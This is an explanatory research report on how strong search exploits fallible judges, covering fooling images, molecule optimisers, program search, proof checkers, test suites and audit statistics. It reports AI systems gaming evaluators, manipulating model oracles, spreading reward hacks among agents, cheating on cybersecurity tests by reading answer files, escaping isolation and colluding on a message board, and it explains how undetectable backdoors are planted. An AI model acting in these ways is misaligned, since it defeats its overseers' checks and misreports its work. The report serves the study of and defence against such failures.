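The evolutionary search stored the highest-scoring image found for each category. At each step it randomly altered a stored image, and the new image replaced the stored one in any category where it scored higher. One version changed individual pixels. The other evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

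| Classifier | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Individual pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Individual pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognise the intended objects in most of these images. The median confidence of 88.11% is similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. For 45 categories, even the pixel version found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images.

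Many of the images contained a feature that distinguishes a category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its categories, so that each category gets far more of the space than its real examples occupy. LeNet's inputs have 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, which allows about $10^{1888}$ different images. Its error rate on handwritten digits is almost no guide to how it classifies the rest.

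When the researchers added 9,000 fooling images to AlexNet's training data as an extra category, the median confidence a new search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of the improvement came from learning the style of the images. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures in the new category, because people had made those pictures with the same kind of pattern-generating network as the fooling images. LeNet, by contrast, was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before, even though fooling images by then made up a quarter of its training set.

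Combining judges did not solve the problem either. When the search used the average score of three different networks, it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights shared some mistakes but not all. They agreed on the label for 64% of the images evolved against one of them, but both were more than 99% confident for only 6%.

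### Molecules and control classifiers

Because different classifiers make partly different mistakes, a classifier that the search never uses can help show whether a rising score is real. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, applied this idea to drug design. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* describes the set-up. The researchers split a set of molecules in two and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target:

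- The optimisation classifier learns from the first part, and the search tries to maximise its score.
- The model control learns from the same part but plays no role in the search.
- The data control learns from the second part and also plays no role in the search.

If the model control's score lags behind the score being optimized, the search is exploiting quirks of one classifier. If the data control's score is lower still, the search is also exploiting quirks of the shared training data.

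The search produced molecules that scored high on the optimisation classifier and low on the controls. The later paper reproduced the experiment on three datasets with three search algorithms, running each algorithm ten times. Its 2021 preprint attributes the gap in scores to problems with the classifiers. The search could still have exploited those problems, since a search can only exploit mistakes that a classifier makes, but this explanation suggests fixing the classifiers before restricting the search.

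Even mild selection should produce some gap, since the highest scores from any fallible classifier tend to be overestimates. The absence of a gap would not prove success, because all three classifiers could overrate the same molecule. Their scores would then rise together, and only a laboratory test would reveal the mistake. Standard benchmarks can be even weaker evidence. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* reports that Renz and colleagues showed a trivial method called AddCarbon could score almost perfectly on widely used tests of molecule generators.

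### Flawed evaluators in program search

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve, a program-search system, to 67 mathematical problems. A language model revises the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually ordinary code written by the user, runs and scores the new ones. Each program typically runs its own search for the best mathematical object it can find in a limited time, perhaps 100 seconds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to tests of millions of candidates, most of which the model would never have written itself.

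AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several. It also sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluators, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that evaluators checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests only whole numbers. The function $x(x-1)$ passes, even though its value at $x = 1/2$ is $-1/4$.

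The researchers avoided this kind of error in a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get through a corridor with two turns. Their evaluator counted only the parts of the object that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout, so it never overstated a volume, and more searching could not inflate the result. They did not use standard geometry software, partly because its errors built up in ways that were hard to control. AlphaEvolve found an object with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

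Evaluators can also test too few cases. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt specified that the method should work on square grids of any size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for those grids but inconsistent on others.

Two further experiments made a cheap language model part of the evaluation. In the first, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning an oracle, a model given the function and instructed not to reveal it. The search began to favour programs that tricked the oracle into revealing the function. Restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no" worked better, but its answers were often wrong. The resulting programs beat those that used no language model, though they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

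The second experiment was a logic puzzle in which cheap models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees the top prize of $110 if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83 because the models could not reliably answer complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then found questions that manipulated the models into abandoning their roles, and these earned the full $110. The evaluator had ranked a correct solution below one that broke the puzzle's rules. Underrating the good solution pushed the search towards a bad one, whereas false rejections in a filter mainly waste draws.

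A group of AI agents can search in a similar way when its members see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so rejecting a submission that exploits a flaw in a test is not enough to stop other agents from using the flaw. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

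### Weaknesses that no efficient test reveals

Developers could test a judge to find its mistakes before a search does. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can fail if the person who trained the judge is dishonest. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

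The first construction uses digital signatures. Anyone can check whether a signature on a message is valid, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The trainer alters an ordinary classifier so that it treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the altered classifier gives whatever verdict the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Without the key, no efficient method can find an input on which the two classifiers differ, so any feasible test will measure the same accuracy for both. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

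Someone who reads the altered classifier's code might notice the signature check. The second construction stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are chosen at random and then fixed. The trainer follows the standard algorithm but draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the verdict.

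Distinguishing such weights from truly random ones means solving a continuous version of learning with errors, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network depends on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted pattern in random data. These results do not cover deep networks whose weights all change during training, although the signature method works for any classifier.

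An efficient search without the key can't find the planted mistakes either. If such a search succeeded more often on the altered classifier than on an honest one, it could be used to test for the backdoor. The danger comes from someone who has the key. In the second construction, anyone who sees an altered input and its original can work out the key by subtracting one from the other. A judge can therefore pass every feasible test and still fail immediately against a search that uses the key. Fooling images are a different weakness, because finding them took no secret information.

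Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences. A little extra training may not remove the backdoor, because a trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary gradient descent doesn't change its weights. The bank could ask for proof that the company ran the training correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers it used. Averaging the classifier's verdicts over many slightly noisy copies of an input blocks changes much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a trainer who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

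### Agents that aim for a high score

Alex Turner's essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) applies a similar concern to AI agents that choose plans by a judge's score. Suppose we want an agent to make as many diamonds as possible, and a judge estimates how many each plan would produce. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent wants the plan with the highest estimate, which may not be the plan that makes the most diamonds.
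2. A fallible judge overestimates some plans. Choosing the highest estimate favours these plans, and the effect grows with the number of plans considered. This is known as the optimiser's curse.
3. When plans can be long and varied, some will mislead the judge very badly. If the judge relies on human opinion, for instance, a plan might manipulate the people concerned.
4. A more capable agent is better at finding such plans, so an agent that cares only about the estimate is in effect searching for the judge's mistakes.

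Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to judge that he works hard. They behave alike until the second child understands his mother's judgement well enough to exploit it. The argument does not apply to every use of a judge in training, because a trained agent may end up pursuing something other than the judge's score. The argument also doesn't require the agent to tamper with the judge.

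One possible answer is to improve the judge along with the agent, since checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner replies that checking is no longer easier when the agent knows how the judge works and designs plans to mislead it. A commenter responds that this argument rules out only simple judges that never change.

Other readers questioned Turner's alternative, an agent that values diamonds themselves. If the agent mistakenly values fake diamonds too, it may fill the world with fakes and see nothing wrong. Instilling exactly the right values also looks no more realistic than building a perfect judge. Turner answers that an agent can have imperfect values without disaster, because an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for plans that exploit errors in its estimates. It chooses among the plans it considers, and if there are only a few, its overestimates will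 usually be small.

Another objection is that such an agent would lose to competitors that search without restraint for the highest-scoring plan. Turner thinks the reverse is more likely, because those competitors would have to spend effort protecting their own estimates from the misleading plans they find.

The fooling images and AlphaEvolve's loopholes support the claim that a strong search finds a fallible judge's mistakes. The essay also expresses doubt that anyone can build a robust judge, even for simple goals. That doubt is too broad for judges of formal objects, since a program that substitutes values into a SAT formula will not accept a wrong assignment, however hard the agent searches. It is more plausible for judges of real-world plans, because those judges have to predict consequences. The case for agents with their own values is harder to assess, because both sides rely mainly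 on thought experiments.

### When the generator can reach the judge

So far, this report has treated the judge as a fixed rule that scores each output. A safe arrangement also requires that the generator can neither alter the judge nor inspect it. If the generator can alter the rule, it can get full marks for any output, however accurate the judge was originally. If it can read the judge's answer key, it can submit correct answers without doing the work.

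*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured what happens when this condition fails. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that each required finding a hidden piece of text, and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading answer files in the evaluation's infrastructure. Even if the checker never accepted a wrong answer, its precision as a judge of hacking skill was only 63%.

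The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the methods shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tests, though it warned that its detection tool could miss cases.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares cheating by 20 models on more ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

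| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates also include behavior other than interfering with a judge, such as when an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Even the lowest rate can matter if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of many runs. If each run has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of 100 runs cheats is 55%, and a successful cheat may well get the top score.

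Keeping the judge on a separate system may not protect it, because agents have broken out of isolated systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had set up a message board and worked together on ways to cheat.

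## Judges that are right on every output

The guarantees in the previous sections all limit how hard a search can push on a fallible judge. A sound judge needs no such limit, because it accepts no bad output at all, wherever the output came from. Its false positive rate $f$ is zero for every generator and every search, so the precision formula for filtering becomes

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + 0\cdot(1-p)} = 1,$$

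provided that the judge accepts some good output that the generator can write. The success rate $p$ cancels, so precision no longer depends on how hard the task is. False rejections only add to the wait, which averages $1/(\tau p)$ draws per accepted output.

The table compares the judge from the filtering example with three sound judges. The last two columns are for a generator that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

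| Judge | Accuracy if half the outputs are good | Precision | Draws per accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones | 96.5% | 4.5% | 48 |
| Accepts 95% of good outputs and no bad ones | 97.5% | 100% | 1,053 |
| Accepts 10% of good outputs and no bad ones | 55% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Accepts 1% of good outputs and no bad ones | 50.5% | 100% | 100,000 |

The judge in the last row is barely more accurate than a coin toss, but it is still perfectly safe. A stronger search makes it faster without making it less safe.

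Testing cannot establish soundness, which takes an argument that covers every possible output. If a judge rejects all 3,000 randomly drawn bad outputs, we can be 95% confident only that $f$ is below about 0.1% for outputs of that kind. At $f = 0.1\%$ and $p = 0.001$, about half the accepted outputs would still be bad. A search may also find kinds of output that the sample did not contain. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, though it rejected 10.4% of right ones. But an audit of similar checkers found one that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, a flaw that a test set with only small answers would never reveal.

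### How a proof checker achieves soundness

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. One rule, for example, derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". If the axioms are true and every rule derives only true statements from true statements, the last line of an accepted proof is true, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

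Mathematicians rarely write out every step of a proof. They use a proof assistant such as Lean, a large program that fills in many steps automatically. Users do not have to trust this automation. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that a carefully written piece of code called the kernel checks every finished proof against the rules and rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) calls trusting only a small kernel the de Bruijn criterion.

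The guarantee depends on the rules being consistent and on the kernel applying them correctly. The evidence that Lean's rules are consistent is strong. *Lean4Lean* (2024), by Mario Carneiro, cites a proof that they are consistent if standard set theory is, together with some widely studied axioms about very large infinite sets. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history, but developers introduced some bugs when they extended the kernel for Lean 4.

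In July 2026, two Lean releases within a week fixed kernel bugs that could make Lean accept a proof of any statement. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Ramana Kumar found a more serious bug (Lean, 2026, release notes of 28 July), which also worked against comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

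Kumar used this bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture. Under this conjecture, we eventually reach 1 if we start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false proof also passed Nanoda, an independent checker. A developer quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in Nanoda. The Lean bug was in the code rather than the underlying theory, and triggering it required sending a specially built definition straight to the kernel.

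Ordinary proofs would almost never do this, so the kernel could have judged millions of them correctly. The danger comes from a search that is free to write unusual code. Adding an independent checker makes the search harder, but the chance that both are wrong is not simply the product of their error rates, because the search can target both at once.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* publicly tests independent checkers, including on proofs that they must reject. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean so that Lean can verify the checker's code. Carneiro reports that this work has exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

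### Faults outside the kernel

A sound kernel does not help if the program around it reports success for something the kernel never checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem with a very short bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof exploited an error in how Lean cuts up strings, and Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel's rules were not at fault.

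Language models have produced such proofs too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command called `apply?` could report success without giving the kernel a complete theorem to check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. In an experiment in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), an attacking model got a Lean proof accepted by writing a custom command that turned off the kernel's check.

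These faults matter more when the checker steers the search than when it only examines the result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a project that translated solutions to about ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into Lean. The solutions already existed, so the search could not adapt to the checker's faults. *Checking the Checkers*, by contrast, describes a training method that rewards a model's most common answer only if Lean accepts a proof of it. In one case, a model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the correct answers.

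If the checker is sound, using it to guide the search affects only how much work the search takes. A valid formal proof of the Navier–Stokes result is equally good whether Lean guided the search or checked only the finished proof. But if the checker has a loophole, training can reinforce proofs that use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend the strictest available checks for training rewards, including a check on which axioms each proof relies on.

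### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no known short proof that a checker could read, but a checker can still test them by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim and a verifier asks the prover questions about it, usually choosing some at random. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) define the two properties the verifier needs in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, where each input $x$ has one correct answer $F^*(x)$.

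- **Completeness:** some honest prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** if $y \neq F^*(x)$, then no prover can convince the verifier that $y$ is correct with probability greater than $s$, the soundness error.

The soundness condition covers every input, every wrong answer and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code, provided the prover does not know the verifier's random questions in advance.

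The test for whether two networks differ, described earlier as a way to check a program, is also an interactive proof. If the networks are the same, even an all-powerful prover can only guess which one the verifier shuffled. One round therefore has a soundness error of one half, and each further round halves it.

Because this error is not exactly zero, a long search can still find a false claim that passes. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses interactive proofs to test language-model agents. In its second tier of tasks, the soundness error is below $2^{-23}$, or about one in 8.4 million. If an agent made a million false claims, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as about 12%. Checking each claim twice with fresh random questions would lower that limit to about one in 70 million. Repeating the check doesn't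 give the same protection with an ordinary judge, because it may make the same mistake every time.

The guarantee also depends on a verifier that follows its instructions exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes fixed, hand-written verifiers from prover–verifier games, which are mainly used to train models to give answers that a weaker verifier can check. A language model acting as the verifier may miss a flawed argument near the limit of its ability. *Trust but Verify* (2026) therefore measures only how well such a system separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, and does not claim that the system is formally sound.

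### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to give an answer together with a proof for a sound verifier. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair of coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that

$$1 \times 212 + (-1) \times 159 = 53$$

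and that 53 divides both numbers.

These checks are enough for any positive answer $y$. If $y$ divides both numbers, it cannot be larger than their greatest common divisor. If $y$ is also a sum of multiples of the two numbers, it must be a multiple of their greatest common divisor, so it cannot be smaller either. The soundness error is therefore zero. The verifier needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions.

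The model had 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues trained it in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

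The first model is the most accurate, but a user cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. With the second model, a user who accepts only proved answers rejects about 39% of the correct ones but never accepts a wrong one. The last model reduces that share to about 3%.

The reinforcement learning run, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof, took more than a month. Showing the model the first few steps of Euclid's method for finding the coefficients worked better, and each run took about 75 minutes. The models trained this way also proved answers for some pairs that required more steps than the training examples showed.

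The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs, but it does not give a new way to find common divisors, since Euclid's method already does that perfectly. Each new task would need its own verifier with a proof of soundness and, under the current method, its own trained model.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If correctness means matching that intention, a checker with a sound kernel can still accept errors.

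Small details of a formal language can cause this. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are typed as natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many problem statements that could go wrong in these ways. They also describe a problem from CombiBench, a collection of formal problems about counting and arrangement, in which $N$ was supposed to be the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but it defined periods in a way that made 0 a period of every sequence. No sequence could meet the conditions, so the theorem was true whatever it concluded, and a trivial proof passed.

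Their audit covered 13 released versions of five widely used benchmarks of formal problems. The versions contain 10,318 problems in total, but the same problem can appear in several of them. The audit produced 4,833 findings, mostly automatic warnings about statements that may be faulty. Only 398 findings have a machine-checked proof that something is wrong. Half of these come from one benchmark, ProverBench, which declared some statements as axioms, so a solver could "prove" them by citing them. There may be more than 398 real faults, because the automatic checks cannot detect a well-formed statement that says something different from the original problem.

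Only some of the faults make a checker less safe. A statement that is impossible to prove wastes effort, like any false rejection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements and tested two models that had solved none of the originals. One model solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two. A checker accepts errors when a statement is weaker than intended. When the researchers tested models on a version of the ProofNet benchmark with these weaker statements repaired, the models' scores fell.

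A similar error affected work on Erdős Problem 124. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version without human help, and the kernel correctly accepted it. But the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, which nobody had noticed until then.

*Checking the Checkers* reports an overall precision of 84.5% for a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them, even though the system used a proof checker.

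The same gap exists in verified software. bumbledraven's 2026 discussion, *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, mentions two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One allowed an attack that could make the verified program unavailable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was in the C++ code that Lean programs run on.

### Test suites as exact judges of a proxy

A test suite is exact in a narrower sense. If it runs correctly, it determines whether a program passes its tests, but a program that passes may still fail on other relevant inputs.

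Rajan measured how often patches could pass the tests without solving the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. An attacking model wrote patches meant to do this. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

*Checking the Checkers* quotes an early result from this study, in which the attacker succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Rajan has since corrected the figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks, because three of the tasks originally counted as successes had passed only with the correct fix. A stronger attacker raised the rate again.

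| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid solution. The tests were the same in every row, so the rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. Some patches were crude. One switched off the fix whenever it detected either of two particular test functions running.

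Ordinary submissions exploit such gaps much less often. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's one-shot attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but a review by several language models confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from the leaderboard. Both counts are lower bounds. An audit called TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, but it used different runs and a different standard of evidence.

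A failed attack does not prove that a judge is sound either. Rajan had an AI agent spend up to an hour trying to cheat on each of 61 science tasks, and it never succeeded. But when Rajan corrupted the reference solutions to 40 of the tasks, five of the graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only a table's row count and smallest value, so it gave full marks even when other entries were not numbers. The agent had attempted four of these five tasks and missed the weakness each time.

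### Is judging easier than producing?

Many proposals for using AI judges assume that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, a Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, and a reader can notice a contradiction in an essay without being able to write a better essay. If this were true in general, people could supervise systems that produce work they couldn't do themselves.

NP includes, by definition, only problems whose certificates are quick to check, so it isn't evidence that answers to other problems are easy to check, though people sometimes cite it as such. Even within NP, the claim that checking is easier than solving depends on the open P versus NP question.

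A small change to a problem can remove the easy check. We can quickly confirm that 300 people are all friends with one another. To confirm that they are the largest such group, we must also rule out every group of 301, and nobody knows a type of short proof that does this in every case. Confirming that a plan is the best, that a design is the cheapest or that a program has no security flaws also requires showing that no counterexample exists.

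Producing an output can also be easier than judging it. Writing a program that runs forever is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it will run forever. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. A dishonest trainer can easily plant the hidden backdoors described in the previous section, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can find them.

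These examples show that judging an arbitrary output can be very hard. A sound judge can avoid this difficulty by rejecting every program without an obvious endless loop and every number given without its prime factors. It then rejects many good outputs but accepts no bad ones, so the approach works if the generator can learn to write outputs in the required form. Someone who produced a number by multiplying two primes can easily supply the factors. Amit and colleagues suggest producing training examples this way, by choosing the factors or proof first and then constructing the problem they solve. This does not help with the backdoor, because the dishonest trainer has good reason to withhold the evidence.

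A judge that can ask questions can check even more claims. *State of the Art Report* (2023) cites Adi Shamir's proof that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. Such a proof can confirm, for example, that no group of 301 friends exists, but the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies a more practical kind of interactive proof to AI safety. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The proof remains sound against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

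All these methods start from a formal definition of a correct answer. Some work, such as a business plan, has no such definition, so we cannot use complexity theory to determine whether it is easier to judge than to produce. A plan may be easy to criticise but take years to evaluate, because its quality depends on how it turns out in practice.

### How well models judge

Language models sometimes judge badly even when judging should be easy. Rejecting an "answer" that consists of one symbol or a stock opening phrase takes no mathematical ability, however difficult the problem. Yet *Checking the Checkers* reports that such answers produced average false positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, all of which are older models.

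Learning to solve problems does not reliably teach a model to judge solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small models on mathematics, rewarding one copy for solving problems and the other for correctly judging its own solutions. They then tested how accurately each copy judged a different model's solutions.

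| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems barely improved judging in the two smaller models, or made it worse. It improved the largest model's judging nearly as much as learning to judge did, so the separation may not hold for larger models. The copies trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the largest model solved 38.4% after learning to judge and 38.9% after learning to solve.

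Even the best judge in the table is wrong about three solutions in ten, and stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch, as the section on filtering explained. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one judge without access to the correct answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the generator improved. It also rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter.

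## Measuring and repairing a judge on the outputs it selects

Most judges are not sound, so people who rely on one need to know how often the outputs it accepts are wrong. They cannot infer this from the judge's accuracy on the generator's ordinary outputs. In the filtering example, the judge was right 98% of the time on the hardest tasks, yet nearly all the outputs it accepted on those tasks were wrong.

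A useful audit therefore draws its sample from the accepted outputs and compares each one with the true standard, usually by asking a person to label it. Suppose a share $h$ of accepted outputs is wrong. The chance that $k$ random ones are all good is $(1-h)^k$, or roughly $e^{-hk}$, which drops below 5% once $hk$ exceeds 3. So if none of the $k$ outputs is wrong, we can be 95% confident that $h$ is below about $3/k$. Finding a few errors raises the limit:

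| Errors found in $k$ labels | 95% upper limit on $h$ | Labels needed to show $h$ is below 1% | Labels needed to show $h$ is below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/$k$ | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/$k$ | 470 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/$k$ | 630 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/$k$ | 780 | 780,000 |

At a minute per label, 300 labels take five hours and 300,000 take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The labels also have to be right. If the labellers miss half of all errors, a clean audit shows only that $h$ is below $6/k$.

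The sample has to come from the selection process that developers will use. For best-of-$n$, that means auditing the winners at the intended $n$. In the three-score example, 80% of winners were good with 16 draws but only 26% with 1,000, so an audit at 16 draws would have greatly overestimated the share of good winners at 1,000.

### Labels that go out of date

An audit covers only the outputs that a particular generator and judge produced together, and a training update changes the distribution of accepted outputs. If no output becomes more than $C$ times as common among those accepted, the limit rises from $3/k$ to at most $3C/k$. If $C$ is 1.2 for each update, a limit of 1% rises to 6% after ten updates and 38% after 20, so developers have to keep labelling accepted outputs for as long as they keep training.

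Even if the generator stays the same, labels can stop giving an accurate measure of the judge if developers repeatedly use them to improve it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could do better than chance on fresh data. A simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set but about 50% on fresh data.

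An analyst can inflate a score without seeing the test data. In machine learning contests, participants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a participant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above half, and takes a majority vote among them. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With 4,000 test labels and 1,000 submissions, by a rough calculation, the vote would score 61%, although its answers to new questions would be no better than coin flips.

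A developer who keeps adjusting a judge and retesting it on the same labels runs a similar search, in which the test set plays the part of the judge. Two remedies limit what each test reveals:

- Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares the score on the training data with the score on the test data. If they are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such cases.
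- Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Its worst error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, instead of the square root.

With $n$ test labels, the Ladder's error is on the order of $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved this to $n^{-0.4}$ with a randomised version.

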